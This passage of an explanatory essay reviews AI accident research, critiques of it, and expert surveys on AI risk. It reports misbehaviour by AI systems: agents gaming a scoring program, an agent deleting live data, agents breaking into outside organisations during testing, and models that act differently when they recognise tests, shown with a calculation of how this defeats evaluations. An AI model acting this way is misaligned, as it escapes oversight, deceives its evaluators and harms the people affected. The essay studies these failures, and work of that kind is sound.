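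Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary training alone. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on that claim. They examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the story at all. With this setup, the model could not learn to answer correctly and could raise its score only by making its answers sound correct.

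Chandna and his co-authors repaired these faults for one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer model but restored the shortened stories, so the original result seems fragile. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often lack full information too, but their paper never mentions this.

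The critics did not repeat the part with human raters or retrain the programming model, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The original experiment therefore still shows that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but no longer shows that this happens under normal conditions. On the scale of evidence used earlier, it is closer to a constructed demonstration, though an unintentional one. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback has led models to mislead people in real products, but they attribute those cases to feedback from users, such as OpenAI's thumbs-up buttons, rather than from paid raters in standard RLHF. Ulurmak and Kurban likewise conclude in their review that sycophancy varies with the task, the preference data and the training.

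### Checking hours of work

Wen's raters judged a single argument or program, but an agent may work for hours and leave a record of hundreds of steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. Suppose a reviewer judges each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and mistakes on different steps are independent. The chance of judging every step correctly is about 90 per cent for ten steps (0.99¹⁰) but about 13 per cent for 200 (0.99²⁰⁰). Real reviewers can do better if they need to check only the finished product, or worse if the agent's summary misleads them.

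The incidents of 2026 show that oversight is difficult in practice, but they don't establish error rates. Even the investigators of the Hugging Face attack left much of the reading to AI agents. Shorter work can be easier to judge, and the volunteer maintainer in the AI Security Institute's tests rejected the malicious code.

Researchers could measure how well people oversee agents by planting known faults in long records of agent work, giving professional reviewers the time they would have in their jobs, and counting how many the reviewers find. Comparing the results before and after a model is trained on those reviewers' approval would also test Wen's claim properly.

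Distributional shift is much better established in deployed systems than failures from weak oversight. Several teams have measured it in models that hospitals use on millions of people. Its known effects are missed warnings and many thousands of false alarms, though nobody has a reliable count of injured patients. Weak oversight has caused at least one large failure in use, the GPT-4o update, which reached many users but has no documented injuries. The more serious prediction, that training will produce errors people cannot detect, still rests mainly on experiments. The shortage of recorded cases is weaker evidence against this prediction than it would be against faulty sepsis alarms, because hospitals can eventually check an alarm against the patient's record, while a reviewer who has been deceived doesn't know there is an incident to report.

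## What did the 2016 list miss, and what did it overstate?

The 2016 list sorts accidents by what went wrong in a system's objective or its learning. In many real cases, something also went wrong outside the system. For example, OpenAI overruled its expert testers, and Replit let an agent reach live data. Raji and Dobbe based a general objection on this point in a 2020 workshop paper. They looked at the causes of real cases that seemed to fit three of the five problems.

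### Two crashes, a contest and a cancer adviser

Raji and Dobbe illustrate the problem of safe exploration with two fatal car crashes. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S was using Autopilot when a truck crossed the road. Neither the car nor its driver braked, and the driver died. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road. Raji and Dobbe count the crashes as exploration because both companies collected data on public roads to improve their software. They argue that the cars were in effect on public trial, so everyone should have expected the software to fail, and the companies should have prepared for it.

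The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such crashes, found serious gaps in that preparation. Uber's test driver was looking at her phone. Her managers could check afterwards how drivers had behaved, but rarely did. Tesla's car monitored how its driver handled the steering wheel, but this did not keep him engaged, and the NTSB listed over-reliance on automation among the causes of the crash.

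Raji and Dobbe say the NTSB declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives a more careful account, in which the NTSB identified the driver's role as the probable cause and named Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of drivers as contributing factors that resulted from its safety culture.

The crashes fit safe exploration only loosely, since collecting data is not the same as trying out risky actions. They are closer to distributional shift, because Uber's software did not identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk and Tesla's did not distinguish the white side of the truck from the sky. However, the NTSB also found that Tesla's system "was not designed to" identify a crossing truck.

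Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix released customers' ratings for the contest, and Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed how to identify people in the data. Customers sued, and Netflix cancelled a follow-up contest. Raji and Dobbe conclude that a company may knowingly accept harm to less powerful people. That is a fair point about companies, but no machine learning system caused this harm. Netflix caused it by releasing the data, and a better objective for its recommendation software would not have prevented it. Amodei and colleagues had listed privacy as a separate problem.

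IBM's Watson is a better match for scalable oversight. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a Watson tool to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy laws blocked access to patients' records, so the tool used official guidelines and journal articles as a proxy for experience with patients. Raji and Dobbe add that Watson could not keep up with new evidence. In 2018, for example, American regulators approved a cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, but the four who had lung cancer were too few to change Watson's advice.

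They give this as a reason the project closed, but their source for the closure dates from 2017, before the drug was approved. They also say that no doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on actual patients. The project therefore wasted a lot of money but caused no known injuries.

Raji and Dobbe draw three conclusions:

- Researchers should study mistakes in engineering practice, such as poor testing or maintenance, as well as flaws in a system's design.
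- They should check their ideas about safety against real cases.
- They should consider everyone a system affects, because a system can do what its designers intended and still hurt other people.

The point about engineering practice identifies an omission by the 2016 paper's own standard. The paper's definition of an accident includes harm from "other machine learning-related implementation errors", but none of its five problems covers such errors. The point about other people goes further, because it is an objection to the definition itself, which depends on what the designer wanted.

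### Does an organisational cause rule out a technical one?

Raji and Dobbe write that reports hardly ever blame these failures on a technological malfunction. Four cases that they selected themselves can't establish that, and both crashes involved a clear technical failure. The Uber crash required both a software failure and an inattentive driver. The car could have braked, despite the company's poor safety culture, if the software had recognised the pedestrian in time, and the driver could probably have braked herself if she had been watching.

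A simple calculation shows why investigators might still concentrate on the people:

crashes = dangerous software errors × share of errors the driver fails to correct

Here are invented figures for a car whose software improves:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors per million kilometres | 100 | 10 |
| Share the driver fails to correct | 2% | 20% |
| Crashes per million kilometres | 2 | 2 |

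The new software makes a tenth as many errors, but drivers trust it more and pay less attention, so the number of crashes stays the same. A company that worked only on the software would miss this. The calculation supports Raji and Dobbe's practical advice, but it doesn't make the technical problem less important. The 2016 paper raised concerns about autonomy because, if nobody is supervising the car, no errors are corrected and crashes depend entirely on the software.

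### The system-safety view

Engineers in fields such as aviation have long known that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, made this one of seven lessons in her book *Engineering a Safer World*, and Dobbe applies all seven to AI. In Leveson's approach, engineers first identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to an accident under the worst conditions. They then place constraints on the software, its operators and the organisation to keep the system out of those states.

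In Tesla's case, one hazard was a car travelling fast with an inattentive driver and software that could not detect crossing traffic. Dobbe suggests that Tesla could make the software detect crossing trucks or restrict it to places where its errors can't be dangerous. Tesla also needs to stop drivers from being inattentive for long periods. Only the first of these remedies improves the machine learning.

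Leveson also holds that whoever or whatever controls a process needs four things: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to act, a way to observe the process, and a model of how it works. Dobbe uses these to examine a Dutch scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. The risk classification system they used relied on illegitimate inputs and did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family. Some families had to sell their homes. One could call this a negative side effect, since the objective left out the people it harmed, but the 2016 list does not cover the families' lack of a proper way to challenge the verdict.

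Leveson also argues that systems tend to drift towards greater risk as they operate, especially when people are under pressure to cut costs. The 2016 paper covers changes in the data but not the gradual neglect of safeguards. Such neglect could make a system dangerous even if it passed every test before release and its data and software have not changed since.

But some of Leveson's findings support the 2016 list. She traces nearly all serious software accidents over two decades to flawed requirements, not coding errors. A requirement states what the software should do, so a wrong objective is a flawed requirement. Her method also has the same difficulty as the vase example, because engineers have to say which states are unacceptable, and it may be impossible to list them all for a chatbot that millions of people use for different purposes. Dobbe accepts that AI's flexibility makes these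 methods hard to apply.

### Failures without a place of their own

Amodei and colleagues excluded deliberate misuse, but jailbreaks are harder to classify as misuse or accident. In a jailbreak, a user disguises a harmful request, for example as part of a role play, and the model complies. The user wants to do harm, but the developer trained the model to refuse. If the model refuses the plain request and fails only with unfamiliar wording, the technical fault is distributional shift.

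It is harder to say whether the 2016 list missed confident falsehoods. The paper predicted that systems would be confidently wrong on unfamiliar data, and gave the example of a medical diagnosis so confident that nobody checks it. But language models also invent facts when answering ordinary questions.

The way developers score answers can encourage this. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses *k* points for a wrong one and gets nothing for admitting that it doesn't know. If its guess has a probability *q* of being right, the expected score for guessing is

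*q* − *k*(1 − *q*)

Guessing raises a model's expected score when *q*, its chance of being right, is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the number of points lost for a wrong answer. If wrong answers lose no points, even a wild guess helps. If they lose 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. A model that guesses when unsure because the scoring rewards it has a wrong objective, which is a problem on the 2016 list.

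Some falsehoods occur simply because the model isn't good enough. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper on the competing meanings of "AI alignment", distinguishes harm caused by incompetence from harm caused by misdirected competence. The robot that hides a mess to earn reward is competent at the wrong thing, whereas a model that confuses two historical figures is incompetent. Amodei and colleagues mentioned models too limited to learn a task, but did not make this one of their five problems.

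The distinction affects what people want fixed. Jha and colleagues point out that someone worried about misinformation will welcome a model that makes fewer factual errors, but someone who fears that AI will escape human control may object that the same improvement makes a badly directed system more capable.

The list also has no separate category for models that behave differently when they detect a test. The 2016 paper comes close with its example of a robot that hides when people are around so they can't tell it about new messes. A model that detects tests can handle both tests and real use, and it uses the difference between them to decide how to behave. One could call that difference a distributional shift, but distributional shift usually causes failures because the system hasn't learned to handle the new data.

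Test results are much less informative when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real uses but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 per cent of tests. Only about 30 out of 300 tests could reveal the problem, and the model would have a 74 per cent chance of passing all 300. If it couldn't recognise tests, that chance would be 5 per cent.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had described a machine that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. The 2016 paper set such extreme scenarios aside, and so also left out a milder form of the problem that testers now have to deal with.

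### Common sense and the vase

The 2016 paper probably overstated how hard it would be to tell a system what to leave alone. According to Amodei and colleagues, a designer really means "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", and nobody in 2016 knew how to put that into a reward function. Today anyone can type it into a language model. Because the model's training text includes many descriptions of rooms, breakages and annoyed owners, it can usually work out that it shouldn't break a vase, even if nobody has mentioned one.

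A system can know that it should leave something alone and still fail to do so, as Replit's agent and Claude Opus 4.7 did. These cases don't show how often this happens, and agents presumably finish a great many tasks without harming anything.

Human history also suggests that common sense is not enough. *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay on Schneier's website, compares AI users to kings and generals whose orders had results they did not expect. The people who carried out those orders had plenty of common sense. The essay argues that AI mainly changes how quickly a wish comes true and how few people have to agree to it first. An official who finds an order foolish can delay or object, but that protection is lost if an AI agent simply carries out the order.

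### Ten failures that training reduced

The list may also have overstated how hard its problems are to fix. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, including flattery, deception, reward hacking and hallucination (here, claims that a given source doesn't support).

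The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each one read earlier research, devised a training method and applied it to a small language model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests of the failure, and the agent tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

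A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The program took the geometric mean across the tests, so a method scored zero overall if at least one test showed no improvement.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the best method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

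The full system also fell well short of eliminating flattery, closing only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap in two comparisons. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers excluded these attempts, but the cheating is still a form of reward hacking by systems meant to make other systems safer.

Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further reinforcement learning, and they warn that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. They chose failures that existing tests can measure, which they contrast with problems of scalable oversight, where human judges may miss the errors. The study is therefore good evidence that developers can reduce a known, measurable failure with fairly few resources, but it provides little evidence about failures that nobody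 can yet measure.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue more broadly that people overstate AI's dangers. Narayanan is the same researcher who identified people in the Netflix data. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to remain a tool that people can control and to change society gradually. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

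*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, distinguishes inventing new methods from developing products and from the spread of those products through society. In slides with the same title, Narayanan stresses the large gap between a capable model and a useful product. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's risks come from its use, so if AI spreads slowly, people have time to notice accidents and correct their causes. A system that took commands too literally would fail at minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. Like Dobbe, they put much of the responsibility for safety outside the model, in audits, monitoring and limits on what the model can access.

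*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a research group that expects very rapid progress, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption at length. They examined about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, for example by predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because companies could not safely test them at full scale.

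"AI as Normal Technology" uses Epic's first sepsis model as an example of why institutions are cautious, but the example seems to show the opposite. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model despite its weaknesses, so safety concerns did not slow its spread much.

AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, not the most cautious ones. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which they could do without waiting for a hospital to buy and install anything. Its forecast that AI will speed up its own development until audits and monitoring no longer suffice is far more speculative.

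Other critics object to the comparison with earlier technologies. *ai is not normal technology* argues that AI isn't normal, though its effects may well arrive gradually at first. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) calls AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, makes the narrower point that the argument does not count against laws on harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation.

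The incidents of 2026 pose a more specific problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. Agents broke into outside organisations while developers were training or testing them, before any customer had used the models. Slow adoption in hospitals and courts would not have prevented these break-ins, but better isolation and monitoring might have. The incidents therefore also support the kind of safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

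### What became of the three trends?

The 2016 prediction depended on a trend toward more reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy. Reinforcement learning became more important, but in an unexpected way. Much of the progress after 2016 came from language models that learned to predict text. Developers then used reinforcement learning to make those models answer as people preferred, and later to improve their coding and work as agents. Ng's point that most of AI's value came from supervised learning was reasonable in 2016 but would be hard to defend now. Amodei and colleagues had allowed for such a change by saying that similar problems would probably arise in other kinds of AI.

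The growth in complexity is clearest in software. In 2016, agents mostly played games or controlled simulated robots. Ten years later, the agents in Chen's study could spend two days reading research, writing code and building on one another's results.

Autonomy has grown unevenly. Software agents now take long series of actions without asking anyone, but Epic's sepsis model still only alerts hospital staff. The 2016 paper describes an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently perceives a shortage. The best-documented agent accidents of 2025 and 2026 involved deleted data and break-ins to computer systems, which are serious but have caused no known deaths.

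The Dutch benefits scandal weakens the paper's claim that systems that only make recommendations are relatively safe. Officials made the accusations, but they based them on bad classifications, and thousands of families suffered.

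## What do AI researchers say about these risks in surveys?

No recorded AI accident has come close to the disaster Bostrom described, so incident databases can't show how likely such a disaster is. Journalists and officials often turn to surveys of AI researchers instead. The best known are by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest.

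AI Impacts published the latest answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, seven months before Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database. None of the four surveys therefore includes researchers' views on the accidents of 2025 and 2026.

The project invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. It drew them from two conferences in 2016 and 2022 and has drawn them from six venues since. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions that year were identical to the earlier ones, so it is reasonable to compare the rounds.

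### The chance of a catastrophe

AI Impacts asks respondents to imagine that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that the median answers in 2016, from best outcome to worst, were 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the median for the worst outcome was still 5 per cent that year. It was also 5 per cent in 2023.

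"Extremely bad" might include disasters well short of extinction. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explains that the project added direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in 2022 to check this. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the answers for the first two years:

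| What causes the extinction or disempowerment | 2022: median | 2022: mean | 2023: median | 2023: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 80 per cent. The median is the middle answer, 5 per cent. The mean is the total divided by nine, which is 16 per cent. If the most worried researcher lowers their answer from 80 to 35 per cent, the mean falls to 11 per cent and the median stays at 5 per cent.

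The median is the middle researcher's estimate, while the mean also depends on how high the most worried researchers' estimates are. Neither is the share of researchers who expect a catastrophe, so a median of 5 per cent does not mean that one researcher in 20 expects one.

In December 2024 the median for the first question doubled to 10 per cent and the mean rose to 18.3 per cent, according to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The doubling may reflect only a small change of opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median can jump from one to the next. If 52 researchers out of 100 answer 5 per cent or less and 48 answer 10 per cent or more, the median is 5. If three of them then move from 5 to 10, the median doubles but the mean rises by only 0.15 points.

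Something like this probably happened. In 2023, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on the question. In 2024, the figure was 51 per cent for the three versions combined. The mean rose by about two points, which is small given how widely individual answers differ.

Researchers' answers vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the 2023 answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. In the latest survey, a quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more. The commentator Richard Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. That is fair on this question, but researchers agree much more on whether safety work deserves a higher priority.

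These figures also cover more than accidents. If a criminal used AI to design a virus that caused extinction, that would count as extinction caused by "future AI advances", but Amodei and colleagues would have called it misuse. Only the question about human inability to control AI comes close to being about accidents. Respondents in both years gave a catastrophe of this kind a higher probability than a catastrophe caused by AI for any reason. This is a logical problem, because the first is one kind of the second and so can't be more probable.

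AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one version of the question. The 2023 groups had 1,321 and 661 people, so the gap between the means is unlikely to be chance. The longer wording probably made respondents think of a particular scenario and judge it more likely. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. It is a reason to distrust any single number from these surveys, although both wordings produced medians well above zero.

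### Russell's argument

AI Impacts also asked about an argument by Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had replied to Etzioni. Russell's argument, from a 2014 essay, concerns what happens when an objective leaves something out. Suppose a program divides 100 hours of a caretaker's time between cleaning and repairs, and its objective counts only cleaning. It will assign all 100 hours to cleaning, although the owner would have been happy with 70 hours of cleaning and 30 of repairs. The program cuts repairs as far as it can because they take hours away from cleaning.

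AI Impacts summarizes the argument as saying that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This is the most general form of the wrong-objective problem in the 2016 list. It covers negative side effects directly and reward hacking in part.

After reading the summary, respondents answered three questions. The 2023 results were:

- On whether the argument points at an important problem, 41 per cent called it very important and another 13 per cent put it among the most important in the field.
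- On how hard the problem is compared with others in AI, 36 per cent called it harder and 21 per cent much harder.
- On how valuable it is to work on the problem today, respondents did not generally rate it above other problems in AI.

The third answer seems to clash with the first two, and AI Impacts did not ask people to explain it. A researcher could sensibly hold all three views. They might think that nobody can make progress until more advanced systems exist, or that a year's work on a very hard problem yields little progress. They might also think the problem is important but not urgent because it seems 24 years away, since the combined forecast in the same survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047.

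Reward hacking in ordinary training has become easier to study since 2023, as Baker's work at OpenAI shows, so the case for waiting is now weaker. We don't know whether researchers have changed their minds.

### How much safety research?

Surveys of AI researchers find the most agreement on whether society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does now. In 2016, 47 per cent of researchers said it should. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2019, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68 per cent wanted safety research prioritised more. AI Impacts found 70 per cent in 2023 and 72 per cent in 2024.

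The surveys defined AI safety differently. Zhang and her co-authors described it as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions", which is close to preventing accidents. AI Impacts defined it more broadly, as any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, including policy research. In 2023 it tested whether the exact description mattered by adding work on biased models to the examples for some respondents, and found that this barely changed the answers.

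The question measures the gap between how much safety research respondents see and how much they want, so the steady figures since 2019 don't prove that opinion has stayed the same. If safety research had doubled between 2019 and 2024 and 70 per cent still wanted more, they would be asking for a much higher level than before. Respondents can also say they want more without giving anything up. The majority would probably be smaller if they had to choose between safety research and their own field.

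Although AI researchers agree on research, they are divided over how fast AI should develop. In 2024, AI Impacts asked them what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Portfolio reports that 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Support for "much slower" had grown from 5 to 9 per cent in a year.

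### Who answered, and who did not

In 2023 AI Impacts emailed 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses (15 per cent). In 2024 it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (about 10 per cent). It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. These response rates are low but not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 per cent overall, but about 10 per cent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

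A low rate does harm only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. In the latest survey 51 per cent of respondents gave a catastrophe at least a 10 per cent chance. Here is what that would mean for everyone AI Impacts invited, if one in ten replied:

| Share of non-respondents who would give at least 10% | Share of everyone invited |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 51% | 51% |
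| 100% | 95% |

The first and last rows are absurd, but the second isn't. If worried people were more likely to reply, the true figure could be a third instead of a half, and no one could tell from the answers alone.

AI Impacts took several steps against this in 2023. Its invitations described the topic only vaguely, so people could not easily decide to take part because AI risk worried or annoyed them. In a trial run, it offered some researchers $50 and others nothing. Those offered money replied much more often, so AI Impacts offered payment to everyone. Payment helps because it attracts people with no strong feelings about the subject. AI Impacts also looked for signs of bias among those who replied and found none large enough to affect the results much. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

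This evidence is reassuring about the makeup of the sample, but it doesn't rule out bias in who replied. AI Impacts can find out where people who ignored the email work or how often others cite them, but not what they think about extinction. If worried and unworried people in the same university department replied at different rates, a comparison of departments would miss it.

The organisers invite researchers who have published at one of six venues, but leading AI companies now publish less there. The 2024 survey's organisers think that staff at these companies are probably under-represented, according to Portfolio. Those staff know the most about unreleased systems, such as the internal models that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. In 2023, the median probability that respondents gave to extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent in both industry and academia, but "industry"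 covers far more than a few leading laboratories.

Interviews with employees don't fill the gap very well, because they show that some insiders are very worried but not how many. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a video series in which the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade admits that the sample is not representative, because it used its own contacts and members of safety teams are over-represented.

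### The critics' objection to the question

Other critics object more to the questions AI Impacts asked than to who answered them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking about the probability of extinction promotes the idea of an AI apocalypse. The critics connect this with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. They say this focus distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the 2023 survey, has long had close links with the movement.

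AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the results by pointing out that every respondent who finished the survey was asked about outcomes like extinction in two ways. The median was 5 or 10 per cent for each of the four wordings used. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on one particular phrase. But it doesn't answer the critics, because all four wordings mention human extinction, and that mention could raise people's estimates in every case.

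A better way to learn what worries researchers is to ask them without suggesting any answers. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that did this, and only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about false information. The 10 per cent median therefore does not show that researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

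The charge that AI Impacts ignores present harms is weaker. In 2023 it asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, and 86 per cent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario; in 2024, 83 per cent did. By comparison, Portfolio gives 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that "concern" could reflect how likely a scenario is or how bad it would be, so the ranking is not a forecast. The organisers also registered their analysis plan for the 2023 survey in advance, which limited their freedom to pick striking results afterwards.

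### A Delphi study

A Delphi study is a form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting judgements from specialists. An ordinary survey collects each person's first answer, but in a Delphi study experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. They can therefore correct misunderstandings without the most senior person dominating the discussion.

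The researchers behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ran three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts from several countries. The experts rated 24 risks for how likely and how severe the harm would be, who was most vulnerable and who ought to deal with it. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from:

- dangerous capabilities of AI systems
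- competitive dynamics, such as companies racing one another
- weapons and cyberattacks
- centralisation of power
- false information

None of these is one of the five accident problems. The last three mostly concern what people do with AI, and competition is more a cause of accidents than a kind of accident. Its high place on the list fits the system-safety view.

Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. They are not independent, because a single large cyberattack could count under several headings. If they overlapped completely, the chance would be only 10 per cent. The experts' answers therefore imply an overall chance somewhere between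 these figures, and asking them for one overall probability would have shown whether they believed it.

The study's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, and at that rate a million deaths is equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who expected computer network failures to cost more than $100 billion but kill no one could therefore report a high chance of catastrophe. The study's figures don't measure the same thing as AI Impacts' extinction figures.

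The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable. They assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These views fit the incidents of 2026, in which a volunteer maintainer and a public health agency dealt with agents they had not asked for.

### The polls of late 2026

After the Hugging Face attack and the public calls to slow down, news organisations began running their own polls. The technology news site Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers online between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8 per cent said it was not plausible at all.

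With so few people, one person's answer changes a result by about a percentage point. Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 names at random, the 30.4 per cent would have a margin of error of about nine points, so the true share could be anywhere from 21 to 39 per cent. The margin doesn't include bias in who chose to answer, which may be larger.

Nearly 40 per cent of the poll's respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, compared with the 34 per cent in AI Impacts' 2024 survey who preferred slower progress. The difference might reflect the events of the summer, or just a different question put to different people, so it is not good evidence of a trend. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured "slowing or stopping" frontier development,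 but combining those two answers can produce a majority when neither has one alone.

A poll of this size can still rule out extreme claims. If only one researcher in 50 took the danger of self-improving AI seriously, a poll of about 100 would be very unlikely to find 65 who called it at least somewhat plausible, even if the sample were badly skewed. Worry about self-improvement was common even though the group leaned towards optimism. Playtech reports that 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29.1 per cent expected it to be bad.

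### Which accident problems have surveys asked about?

AI Impacts has never asked researchers how likely each of the five problems of 2016 is to cause accidents. Some of its 2023 questions come fairly close:

| Problem | Nearest question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Does Russell's argument point at an important problem? | 54% said it was very important or among the most important |
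| Reward hacking | Will some leading AI systems in 2043 find unexpected ways to achieve goals? | 82% said likely or very likely |
| Scalable oversight | Will users in 2028 be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices? | 20% gave it better than even odds |
| Distributional shift | Will some leading systems in 2043 frequently surprise humans? | 69% said likely or very likely |
| Safe exploration | None | |

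Every row in the table is only a loose match. Users might understand a system's reasons and still have no time to check its work. A model can surprise people by being brilliant, while the sepsis models failed on unfamiliar patients for years without surprising anyone. "Unexpected ways to achieve goals" includes an elegant new proof as well as a rigged test.

The question about 2043 also sets a very low bar, because a single leading system would be enough to meet it. OpenAI's boat-racing agent had already found an unexpected way to score points in 2016. In 2023, nearly a fifth of respondents still did not think any leading system was likely to do this in 2043.

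## How do researchers come to their views?

Surveys seldom ask researchers how they arrived at their opinions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how well they knew the arguments and whether they agreed with them. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent did safety research. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

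### What researchers know about the arguments

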